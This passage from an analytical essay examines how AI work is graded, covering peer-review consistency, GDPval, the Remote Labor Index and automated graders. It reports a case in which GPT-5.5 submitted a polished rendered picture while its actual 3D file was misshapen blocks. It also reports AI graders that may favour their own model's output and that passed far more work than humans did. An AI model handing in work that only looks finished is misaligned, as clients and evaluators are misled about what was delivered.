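| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of decisions that split | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

The committees agreed on about three quarters of the papers, mainly because both rejected most of them. Each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If the 2021 committees had accepted papers at random, at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1% of them. Their Cohen's kappa was therefore about 0.35.

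The 2014 sample was small, so Cortes and Lawrence estimated that a second committee would repeat between 38% and about 62% of acceptances. The 2021 figures count 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%. But some authors wrote a full reply only for the copy with better scores, which may have increased disagreement.

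Much of the inconsistency seems to come from differences of opinion. Cortes and Lawrence used a statistical model to split each 2014 score into the paper's quality as all reviewers saw it, the reviewer's general severity, and that reviewer's own view of the paper. After they removed severity, the shared and personal parts were about equal.

### Do experts at least agree on clear failures?

Counts of accepted and rejected papers can't test the common claim that experts disagree about middling work but can still recognise bad work. In 2021, only 14.9% of the papers that one committee rejected were accepted by the other, whereas 50.6% of the papers that one accepted were rejected by the other. This difference seems to support the claim, but most papers were rejected, so a committee choosing at random would have repeated 77% of the rejections anyway. After correcting for chance, rejections were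 no more repeatable than acceptances. That would be true of any two committees that accept the same share of papers, so it isn't evidence against the claim either.

Borderline papers explain a good part of the disagreement, but not all of it. Area chairs marked decisions that could have gone one step up or down, and if these near misses count as agreement, the 2021 split rate falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. The organisers also surveyed the chairs of split papers and received responses about 99 of the 203. In 48% of the responses, the chair described the paper as borderline, but in 45% the chair stood by the original decision. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite decisions.

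The committees also disagreed on the best papers. Between them, they picked 51 of the papers for a talk or a "spotlight", the conference's two honours. Only three received an honour from both committees, while 26 were honoured by one and rejected by the other. This may be partly because chairs chose these papers for broad appeal as well as quality.

Reviewers may be better at identifying poor papers, but the evidence is modest. Cortes and Lawrence checked seven years later how often the 2014 papers had been cited. Review scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers, and a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers they could trace. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. A correlation that low is only weak support for this conclusion, and citations are a rough measure of quality. One rejected paper was cited more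 than all but two of the accepted ones.

Some failures become clear only after someone finds the error. In 2021, the organisers turned down four papers that one committee had accepted, one of them as a spotlight, because of what they considered a fatal flaw. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. The chairs also reported incorrect proofs and faulty methods that only one committee had noticed. So the reply is plausible for visibly bad work, but whether hidden errors are found depends on who checks. This matters for AI data analysis because, as Rewolinski and colleagues point out, a report can look polished even when the agent has made an unreasonable choice in cleaning the data.

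### What "publication-ready" can mean

In the 2021 results, the pass rate depends on the acceptance rule: 11% of papers pass if both committees must accept, about 23% if a single committee decides, and 34% if either acceptance is enough. A developer who sends an AI-written paper to several venues and reports the one that accepted it is using the most generous rule. A claim that an AI system writes publishable papers should therefore include the number of submissions and rejections, and the pass rate of human papers under the same rule.

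NeurIPS also applies a different standard from Ho's. The conference accepts about a quarter of its submissions and judges them partly on originality, while Ho only had to decide whether he would publish one article. Experts might agree more often on a lower standard, such as whether every number is correct and every claim has support, but these experiments didn't test that.

Cortes and Lawrence suggest asking reviewers for separate scores on clarity, rigour, significance and originality, because reviewers may weigh these differently when they give a single score. The programme committee would then decide how to combine the scores. More reviewers per paper would also help, though in their simulation each extra reviewer helped less than the one before.

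However, they warn against pursuing consistency for its own sake. If every committee had the same mistaken taste, some kinds of good paper would never get in, whereas inconsistent committees give them a chance. An evaluation that relies on one automated grader carries a similar risk, because the same bias applies to every deliverable. With several independent judges, an evaluator can report that six of ten editors would publish the work, which is more informative than calling it "publication-ready".

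## GDPval: experts compare AI work with a professional's

GDPval uses repeated expert judgement to grade ordinary office work. For each task, professionals compare an AI system's deliverable with another professional's, without being told which is which. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports the result as a win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which the graders judge the AI's deliverable at least as good as the professional's.

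### From occupations to verdicts

OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector it picked the highest-earning occupations whose work is mostly digital, which gave 44, including software developers, social workers and film editors. It then recruited people with at least four years' experience in those occupations, and 14 years on average. Each had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz.

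These experts wrote 1,320 tasks based on work from their own jobs. Each task consists of a brief, usually with reference files, and a professional's deliverable. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. At least three people reviewed each task. A generalist checked it against the project's rules, and someone from the occupation checked that it was typical of the job and that a colleague could complete it with the material supplied. Another expert then worked with the author until the task was good enough.

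OpenAI published the briefs and reference files for 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and its main results come from this set. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a leaderboard that reuses the tasks, shows one in full. The task is to make a one-page stage plan for a touring band, with an icon for every amplifier and microphone, lists of inputs and outputs, and the monitors numbered counterclockwise from stage right. A program could check the numbering if it could read the plan, but it takes someone who has worked with bands to tell whether a venue's crew could set up from it.

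To grade a task, an expert in the occupation reads the brief and the reference files, ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables and explains the choice in writing. The grader can prefer an AI deliverable that takes a different approach from the professional's, which avoids the problem with marking the red-card analyses by their distance from a reference. But the AI's work is still compared with the professional's, so a careless professional deliverable makes it easy for the AI to win.

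### What the grading costs

Patwardhan and colleagues tested seven models on the 220 tasks. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, making nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. An expert grading a task for the first time took 109 minutes on average, so grading one model takes about 3,600 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. The researchers used median wages to estimate the cost of a review at $86, or about $170,000 per model.

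The true figures are probably lower, because an expert who already knows the files should grade the next deliverable faster, and ranking several deliverables at once produces several comparisons. But few outside groups could afford to repeat the grading even at half the price.

Review time also affects how much work AI saves. GPT-5 produced its deliverables about 90 times as fast as professionals, who needed 404 minutes on average. If a professional reviews GPT-5's attempt and redoes the whole task whenever the attempt is worse than a human's, which happened 61% of the time, the expected total is about 360 minutes: 4.5 for the AI, 109 for the review and 246 for the redone work. That is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. With the older GPT-4o, the same procedure takes longer than doing the task unaided. The calculation understates the savings when an attempt is worse than a human's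 but still usable, because it assumes the professional discards it.

### What 71% agreement means

Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 if the expert prefers the AI's deliverable, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the expert prefers the professional's. For two experts with scores H₁ and H₂,

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Two experts' verdicts on the same deliverable score 1 if they match, 0.5 if only one is a tie, and 0 if one is a win and the other a loss. If three experts call a deliverable a win, a tie and a loss, the three pairs score 0.5, 0.5 and 0, an average of one third. Agreement averaged 70.8% across all the deliverables that at least two experts graded. This isn't the share of identical verdicts, because a tie paired with a win or a loss earns half credit.

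OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues explain in the 2026 version of the paper that the grader receives the brief, the reference files, both deliverables and a rubric, and picks the better deliverable. They report that it agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, only 5% below the experts' agreement with each other.

The gap between the automated grader and the experts looks larger after a correction for chance agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues consider Cohen's kappa less suitable here because the scores are ordered, but a rough correction is possible. On GDPval's agreement measure, two graders who give verdicts at random, at the same rates as each other, score at least 50% whatever those rates are. The experts' agreement is therefore at most about 42% of the way from chance to perfect, not far from the 0.35 for the 2021 NeurIPS committees. If the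 automated grader gives wins and ties at about the same rates as the experts, its agreement with them is about 31% of the way, roughly a quarter less than the experts' agreement with each other.

A simple model shows what this disagreement does to a win rate. Suppose there are no ties, and for each task one deliverable is better in the sense that most experts would choose it. Each expert picks it with probability q. Two experts agree if both pick it or neither does, so

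q² + (1 − q)² = 0.708

which gives q ≈ 0.82. The AI then wins 82% of comparisons on tasks where its deliverable is better and 18% on the others:

| Share of tasks on which the AI's deliverable is better | Win rate the experts would report |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18% |
| 40% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 100% | 82% |

Disagreement among the experts hardly changes a score near 50%, but it shrinks the differences between systems by about a third. A system that improves from 40% to 60% appears to gain only 12 or 13 points, and one whose deliverable is better every time scores only 82%. These figures assume that the amount of disagreement is constant, but the experts agreed more about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. GPT-4o scored 12.5%, below the 18% minimum that constant disagreement would imply.

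A win rate of 50% can also describe two very different systems. One produces work so close to the professional's that experts choose between the two almost at random. The other is clearly better on half the tasks and clearly worse on the rest. Agreement between experts distinguishes these systems, because it would be about 50% for the first and nearly 100% for the second. In GDPval it was 71%, somewhere in between. A manager would want to know which tasks the AI does well, and an average over 44 occupations doesn't show that.

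Sampling error adds a few points of uncertainty. The 1,980 comparisons aren't independent, because nine of them share each task. For a rate near 50%, the margin would be about 2 points either way if they were independent, and nearly 7 points if all nine comparisons on a task always had the same result.

### A second look at GPT-5's losses

Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts how bad GPT-5's work was in a sample of the comparisons it had lost. The most common rating, at roughly half, was "acceptable but subpar", meaning a client could use the work but the professional's was stronger. About 29% of the ratings were "bad", meaning unfit for use, or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were catastrophic. The definition of catastrophic includes insulting a customer, giving a wrong diagnosis and recommending fraud.

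In the remaining 23%, the second expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's. That is about what the experts' general level of disagreement would predict, which is 24% under the simple model above. The option was worded as disagreement with the first grader, so the second experts presumably knew the earlier verdict, which may have made some of them reluctant to overturn it.

A win rate doesn't show these differences, because a report that loses for lack of detail counts the same as one that recommends fraud. Two systems that each lose 40 of 100 comparisons would get the same score, even if one always lost narrowly and the other made three dangerous errors.

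The rare catastrophic errors can matter more than the rest. GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons, so if 3% of those losses were catastrophic, nearly 2% of all its deliverables were. A professional's version cost $361 on average. If a company used GPT-5's work without review and saved that whole amount every time, catastrophic errors would cancel the savings once they averaged about $20,000 each. A wrong diagnosis could easily cost more. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their savings estimates leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

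The severity ratings cover only the losses, so they leave out any polished deliverable that won despite a serious error the grader overlooked. The experts also didn't rate the professionals' deliverables on the same scale. Professionals make dangerous mistakes too, and it is hard to say whether 2% is high without knowing how often they do.

### Recognisable style, formatting and missing context

The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI removed model names from the files but left the style and content unchanged. Its own models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. A grader who recognised the AI's work might have marked it down out of dislike or up out of admiration, so the direction of any bias is unclear. Evaluators could easily test for this by asking graders, after each verdict, which deliverable they thought came from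 an AI. A difference in win rate between graders who guessed correctly and those who didn't would give a rough idea of the effect, although clumsy AI work is also easier to spot.

Appearance affected the results. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, and Patwardhan and colleagues say it did particularly well on aesthetics, such as document formatting and slide layout. It won only 14% of comparisons on plain text but 45–48% on PDF, Excel and PowerPoint files, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). Part of that difference may come from the tasks, since the occupations that deliver plain text differ from those that deliver slides.

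An experiment with GPT-5 is better evidence, because the tasks stayed the same. Before the experiment, more than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt telling it to turn each file into images, look at them and fix what was wrong. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by 5 percentage points. They also told it to check for correctness, so better formatting may not account for the whole gain.

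Graders can reasonably penalise black squares, as any client would, but a broken layout may be easier to notice than a wrong number, which they have to look for. Experts cited broken formatting for 5.1% of GPT-5's deliverables and factual errors for only 2.2%. Patwardhan and colleagues conclude that factual errors were relatively rare, but their count includes only the errors that graders noticed and chose to mention. All the categories of reasons together cover about 18% of GPT-5's deliverables, far less than the share that lost to the professional's work.

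GPT-5 also did worse with less context. In a separate test, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the briefs to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and what format to use. GPT-5 struggled to work out what was missing. The comparison may have been uneven, since the professionals who made the reference deliverables presumably knew the full context. The test also used an earlier version of the task set, so its win rates can't be compared with the main ones. Still, the result suggests that the main scores depend partly on the quality of the full briefs, 89% of which graders rated as well specified.

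### Later scores, and who gave them

In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. The first version of the paper described this as just over half of the tasks, and the 2026 version corrected it to just under half. Scores have risen a lot since then, but the grading has changed as well:

| Reported | Top system | Score | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% wins or ties | Experts, three per deliverable |
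| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74% wins or ties | Experts, number not stated |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% wins or ties | Not described with the score |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 Elo, against other AI systems | A panel of AI models |

The February figures come from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), the Epoch AI review that found such tasks too self-contained. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, while GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting won 50% and tied 21%. The gap between them is 10 points if only wins count, but 3 points if ties count too. Brand and Burnham prefer to include ties because on some tasks there may be little room to improve on the professional's work. Epoch AI's page of GDPval results shows only wins by default.

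The April scores come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). GPT-5.4 scored 83.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. OpenAI ran the comparison, which included two of its own models, and describes the tasks but not the graders. If experts graded as they did in 2025, GPT-5.5's work was at least as good as a professional's in about 85% of comparisons, which is a very large change in seven months. The rate doesn't indicate whether the losses in the other 15% were narrow or dangerous.

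Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, runs its own version, GDPval-AA, on the 220 public tasks. It gives every model the same tools and has AI models compare the deliverables. The first version used a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro, and compared AI systems only with each other, so it couldn't produce a win-or-tie rate against professionals, as Brand and Burnham note. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis switched to a panel of three AI judges and reset the scale so that human work scored about 1000, according to *GDPval-AA v2*, a wiki page on systems-analysis.ru. The current version sets the scale by fixing an AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains. Its scores therefore don't directly compare models with professionals.

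The top three models on that leaderboard have close scores. Claude Opus 5.5 has 1866 points, Muse Wonder Full 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 1856, each plus or minus about 26. A lead of 9 or 10 points means winning about 51% of comparisons, so the order of the three could easily be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5's lead over Claude Opus 5, which has 1730 points, is less likely to be due to chance and means winning about 69%. These percentages describe the preferences of AI judges, which may differ from those of experts.

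OpenAI's automated grader agreed less with the experts when it graded capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that AI models tend to favour their own output. A panel of AI judges from different companies should reduce this problem, but it won't remove a preference that all the judges share. The grader also couldn't reliably handle 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as needing internet access or programming languages other than Python, and the agreement figures exclude those tasks. OpenAI still recommends expert comparison and doesn't regard the grader as a full substitute.

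### How much of a job the tasks cover

Brand and Burnham call the tasks self-contained because each is a single exchange in which the AI reads a brief containing everything it needs, works alone and hands in its files. Nobody changes the request or comments on a draft, as Ho did on his article, and the AI doesn't have to sort through irrelevant files or remember company policies. A high score would therefore mean mainly that people can delegate more tasks and spend more time planning and checking.

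OpenAI concedes most of this. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks are precisely specified and allow no interaction, and that GDPval leaves out physical work, proprietary software, communication between people and work that relies on extensive tacit knowledge. They also call 44 occupations with 30 tasks each an initial cut. Brand and Burnham therefore agree with them about what GDPval measures, and mostly disagree with people who treat a high score as evidence that a job can be automated.

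Some of the tasks are also becoming outdated. More than half depend on web research, and Brand and Burnham found two public tasks whose sources had already gone offline. About 5% are set in what is now the past, such as one that asks for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model that can look up what happened has an advantage over the professional, who couldn't, so part of any rise in scores could come from hindsight. But hindsight can't explain most of the rise since 2025, because it affects so few tasks.

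They also raise the question of whether the expert graders judge work as a paying customer would or by superficial features. The written reasons help a little because they show what each grader noticed, but a customer would also find out later whether the work held up in use.

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) compared gains on GDPval with changes in how business customers used the company's models. Departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on the benchmark tended to shift faster towards the most advanced models. Across 19 departments the correlation was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With so few departments, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance, and use is only a rough guide to quality. OpenAI concludes that benchmarks may help forecast use but don't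 account for everything that influences it.

In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) object to choosing occupations by their share of GDP. They expect AI revenue to concentrate in a few fields, such as chip design and cybersecurity, and their own benchmark leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12% on it. This is consistent with a score of 85% on GDPval, because GDPx is designed to test the hardest valuable work, while GDPval covers a broad range of common work.

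Brand and Burnham's review also covers the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, and APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The tasks take a professional about two hours on average. The AI works in a file system that contains duplicates, half-finished projects and documents about other clients. In one task, it has to decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law. The same folders also contain files on an unrelated client and on non-European privacy laws.

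An AI model grades the answers against a rubric of separate facts. Brand and Burnham find this reasonable because the facts are fairly objective and about 90% of the answers are text. Grading this way also costs far less than 109 minutes of an expert's time, though a list of facts can't measure how well a memo is organised or whether a client would trust it. Brand and Burnham also worry that using AI models to make the tasks harder may have made them less typical of real work, and that the scores may understate what the tested AI could do, because it had to manage 79 tools, many of them wrappers around software it probably knew how to use directly.

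Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score in February 2026, at 30%. By September, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%, with a margin of 4.7 points. Mercor released a revised set of tasks in between, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

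## The Remote Labor Index: would a paying client accept it?

A freelancer's client either accepts the work or sends it back. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, built a benchmark around that decision. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 freelance projects and reports that the best AI system did acceptable work on only 2.5% of them. A month earlier, the top system on GDPval had matched or beaten professionals in nearly half of its comparisons.

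Many of the projects require design, video, audio or 3D modelling. In one, a client wants a 3D model and photorealistic pictures of their engagement ring with a different stone. Another is to build a browser game in which players merge falling objects. Each project includes the client's brief, any input files and a paid professional's deliverable. The professionals took 28.9 hours on average, about four times the average for a GDPval task, though half the projects took 11.5 hours or less. The median price was $200.

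Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They collected 550 projects and kept fewer than half. They excluded work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, and work whose quality takes time to show, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also excluded content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects. Because of these exclusions, the score is not an estimate of how much freelance work AI can do. Leaving out writing lowers the score, and leaving out work that requires talking to clients probably raises it.

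### What the graders decide

A grader reads the brief, looks through the professional's deliverable and compares the AI's version with it. The grader then chooses one of three verdicts and explains the choice in writing:

1. The AI's version is worse than the professional's, and a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It meets the brief as well as the professional's version does, and a reasonable client would accept it.
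3. It meets the second standard and is also better overall than the professional's version.

Three graders judge each deliverable independently and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that get the second or third verdict.

The "reasonable client" is meant to stop graders from applying their own taste. If the professional's version has a small flaw or omission, the AI's version is allowed similar ones. This ties the standard to work that, in most cases, a client paid for.

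However, the second verdict requires a deliverable to be both acceptable to the client and as good as the professional's. A client might accept a slightly weaker logo, but none of the three verdicts fits that case. Such cases may be common, since experts rated about half of GPT-5's sampled losses on GDPval "acceptable but subpar". If graders reject such work, the automation rate understates how much clients would accept. Adding a fourth verdict for acceptable but weaker work would make it possible to measure the difference.

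Mazeika and colleagues first tried a separate rubric for each project, but found that a deliverable could meet the criteria and still look unprofessional, especially in design. Ho's article had a similar problem. Holistic judgement was also quick, taking 11.4 minutes on average, about a tenth of the time for a first GDPval review.

Graders could judge most of the AI work quickly because they could stop as soon as they found a critical flaw. In a review of about 400 evaluations, 45.6% of deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files, and some had more than one of these problems. One video lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. Accepting a deliverable takes longer because the grader has to check everywhere a flaw might be, and the instructions set a limit of 20 minutes. Mazeika and colleagues expected graders to need more time as AI work improved.

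The graders also know which deliverable is the AI's, and their training covers typical AI faults, such as nonsensical text in images. This helps them find real problems but may make them stricter with AI work than with a person's. The organisers could test for this by hiring a second professional for some projects and presenting that work as the AI's. This would also show a competent human's score, which is probably below 100%.

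### Comparing AI systems with each other

When nearly every deliverable fails, the automation rate can hardly distinguish between systems. Mazeika and colleagues therefore ran a separate comparison, in which graders saw two AI deliverables alongside the professional's and judged which was closer to being acceptable and which was better overall. The researchers used the judgment of overall quality if both deliverables were acceptable, and the judgment of acceptability otherwise. They converted the results to Elo scores, with human work set at 1,000.

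Manus, the AI agent with the highest automation rate, scored 509, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 411. That gap means Manus would win about 64% of their comparisons, although it passed only four more projects. The scale is less exact for comparisons between AI and people. A score of 509 implies that Manus would beat the professional about 5.6% of the time, more than twice its actual rate of 2.5%.

### From 6 projects to 99

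Scores have risen quickly since the release. The mid-2026 figures below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the latest come from Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. The project counts are the whole numbers that fit the published percentages.

| Reported | AI system | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
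| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Some reports, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, give Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, graders had evaluated only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. That score is consistent with 35 passes out of 218. If graders didn't later change those verdicts, Fable 5 passed three of the remaining 22 projects.

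Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official leaderboard, states that scores use only the 230 private projects, but several of the published percentages match a total of 240 projects, not 230. For example, five passes are 2.1% of 240 but 2.2% of 230. The scores therefore seem to include the ten public projects, which later models could have seen in training. Passing all ten for that reason would add only about 4 percentage points to a model's score.

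The leaderboard gives no confidence interval for the automation rate, but a rough one is easy to calculate. If a system passes a share p of n projects, the 95% interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For Fable 5, p is 38/240, or 0.158, and the margin is 0.046, so the interval runs from 11.2% to 20.5%. For Fable 5.2, it runs from 35.0% to 47.5%. These intervals account for luck in which projects the organisers collected, but not for graders who are consistently too strict or too lenient. The jump to Fable 5.2 is far too large to be explained by that luck, but the difference between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is only one project and could be.

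Part of the earlier rise came from giving the AI systems more help. In 2025 the average AI deliverable cost $2.34, and no system spent more than $30 on a project. By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety was allowing up to 24 hours and $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per word. It also added a second AI agent that criticised each deliverable until it approved the work or the money ran out. The set-up can affect results a lot, as in 2025, when GPT-5 passed four projects working through a command line but only two operating a desktop. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore fairly measures what AI systems could do with the tools available at the time, but not how much the models alone improved.

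Anthropic published the November scores when it released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The product page refers readers to a longer technical document for the method and doesn't name the graders. Scale Labs normally runs the manual grading. Who or what graded the work matters because an automated grader had already given much higher scores than people did.

In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, Hinchcliffe (2026) estimates that the score has doubled roughly every three months and warns against projecting that rate far ahead. The score also cannot keep doubling for long, since two more doublings from 41.3% would exceed 100%.

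Manus's six successful projects were worth $1,720 out of about $144,000, or 1.2%. A few expensive projects account for much of the total, so a system could pass half the projects and still earn much less than half the money.

### Does 94.4% agreement mean the graders are reliable?

Mazeika and colleagues report that the graders agreed 94.4% of the time on the automation verdict, and they call this high reliability. But raw agreement is a poor guide when almost everything fails. If two graders each passed 3% of deliverables at random, they would agree with probability

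0.97² + 0.03² = 0.942

or 94.2% of the time. On those assumptions, Cohen's kappa would be only about 0.04.

The figure appears to come from the graders' training. Mazeika and colleagues revised the instructions until agreement on a random subset of projects reached at least 85%, and the final version reached 94.4%. They don't give the size of the subset or the share of it that passed. The 85% target was low, since graders who passed 3% of projects at random would have exceeded it.

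Scale Labs says the 94.4% agreement was achieved "using a majority vote from three independent evaluators". This is confusing, because a majority vote produces only one verdict, with no second verdict to compare it to. The figure makes more sense as agreement between individual graders before the vote.

On that reading, if the 94.4% applied to all the deliverables in the main results, 5.6% of pairs of verdicts disagreed. When three graders split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so the graders must have split on about 8.4% of deliverables. The six AI systems passed on 25 of 1,440 attempts, or 1.7%, so split votes were about five times as common as passes.

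These numbers also give a range for how often individual graders passed a deliverable. If every accepted deliverable got two votes out of three, the individual pass rate was 3.4%. If every one got all three, it was 4.5%. Kappa would be 0.14 in the first case and 0.35 in the second, and 0.35 is about the value for the 2021 NeurIPS committees. The true kappa could be higher, because the researchers later rechecked the passes and may have overturned some that the graders had agreed on.

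So the graders probably agreed more often than chance would predict, but the 94.4% mostly reflects how easy it was to agree on rejecting bad work. It is weak evidence that three other graders would have accepted the same few deliverables.

The rechecks are more useful evidence. Mazeika and colleagues audited every deliverable that the graders had passed, which should have removed most of the undeserved passes. Two of the researchers also regraded 50 randomly chosen projects and found no wrongful rejections. With 95% confidence, the rate of wrongful rejection is therefore at most 5.8%. At that upper limit, about 14 of Manus's 234 failures would be wrongful rejections, more than twice the number of projects it passed.

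Agreement would be much more informative at today's pass rates. If graders pass 41% of deliverables, they would agree by chance only about 52% of the time, so 94.4% agreement would give a kappa of 0.88. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work became harder to judge. Having several graders mark Fable 5.2's deliverables independently, and publishing every vote, would show whether agreement has fallen.

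When graders compared two AI deliverables, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with about a third if they had chosen at random among the three answers. They made opposite choices only 5.9% of the time, so in most disagreements one grader saw a tie and the other had a preference.

### An automated grader that passed too much

Manual grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated grader. It is an AI agent that opens both deliverables in ordinary software, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted a single threshold until the grader passed about as many deliverables from four older models as people had. They then gave it work from two newer models:

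| Whose deliverables | Human graders passed | Automated grader passed |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models, used for the adjustment | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated grader passed 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while people passed 15, so at least 28 of the grader's passes were wrong by the human standard. For Claude Opus 4.8, at least 25 of the grader's 45 passes were wrong. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar results.

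The match on the older models was weak evidence that the grader was accurate. People had passed about 32 of those models' 960 deliverables, and a grader that passed 32 different ones would have matched that total too. The researchers had also set the threshold to produce that total, so only the newer models tested the threshold.

The automated grader was better at ranking. Its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking. It put both new models well above the older ones, though it exaggerated the gap. The Center for AI Safety concludes that such a grader can track relative progress but can't replace people in measuring how much work is acceptable. Even for ranking, it would need regular checks, because this test covered only a few models, and the old and new ones differed greatly.

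Raising the threshold would lower the two new scores, but the next models might be different again. The only way to find out would be to have people grade their work, and the automated grader was meant to avoid that expense.

### The bathroom that was only a picture

The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that judging this work takes the same skills as doing it. The grader has to open files in professional software, use it competently and notice what a client would notice. AI agents were still weak at this, so the automated grader had much the same limits as the systems it judged.

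One project shows what such a grader could miss. The client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and asked for a bathroom redesign, including photorealistic pictures of the design and the 3D file behind them. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was a set of misshapen, untextured blocks.

Someone who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work, but opening the 3D file shows at once that the bathroom in the picture is missing. This matters to the client, who couldn't move a wall in the model or get a view from another angle. Human graders were warned in training about inconsistencies between files. An automated grader could make a similar check by rendering the 3D model from the same viewpoint and comparing the result with the picture, if it could use the software reliably.

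The example supports the explanation but doesn't prove that it accounts for most of the mistaken passes. If it does, the automated grader should be much less accurate on projects with 3D files than on projects whose files it can read directly, such as written reports. The researchers could test this with the verdicts they already have.

The second agent that criticised deliverables before submission may also have made the automated grader more generous. Like the grader, it opened files, took screenshots and checked the work against the brief. If both missed the same faults, the newer models would have fixed the problems the grader could detect and left in those that only a person would notice. Running the same models without the critic and grading both sets of deliverables would show whether it had this effect.

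### Why longer projects weren't harder

METR bases its time horizons on the assumption that AI succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. The Center for AI Safety checked for this pattern by grouping the projects according to how long they took the professional. Success rates didn't fall for longer projects and, if anything, rose slightly.

The likely reason is that the projects involve very different kinds of work. A longer coding task usually has more parts and more chances to go wrong. But the hours a professional needs don't predict difficulty for AI well when comparing projects as different as a drawing and a piece of music. An illustration may take a person many hours, while a model can generate one in minutes. Transcribing music or testing a fast-moving game may be quick for a skilled person, but the models of mid-2026 couldn't do either.

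Length might still matter within each kind of work. If the short projects include more of the work that AI does badly, averaging across all kinds of work could hide the effect. The data are also limited. The freelancers reported their own hours, often in round numbers, and 16% of the projects have no recorded time. GPT-5.5 had only 15 successes across all the groups.

A score of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that Fable 5.2 can handle projects up to a certain length. Someone deciding what to delegate would learn more from separate scores for animation, floor plans and data analysis. But with 240 projects in 23 categories, each category has only about ten, and a score of 50% on ten projects has a margin of error of about 30 points either way.

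## HealthBench and PaperBench: experts write the criteria in advance

The Remote Labor Index team gave up on rubrics because a deliverable could meet the criteria and still look unprofessional. OpenAI chose rubrics for two benchmarks it released in 2025. HealthBench tests medical advice, and PaperBench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper. In both, experts write the criteria in advance, and an AI model checks the output against them one at a time.

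### Points for and against a medical answer

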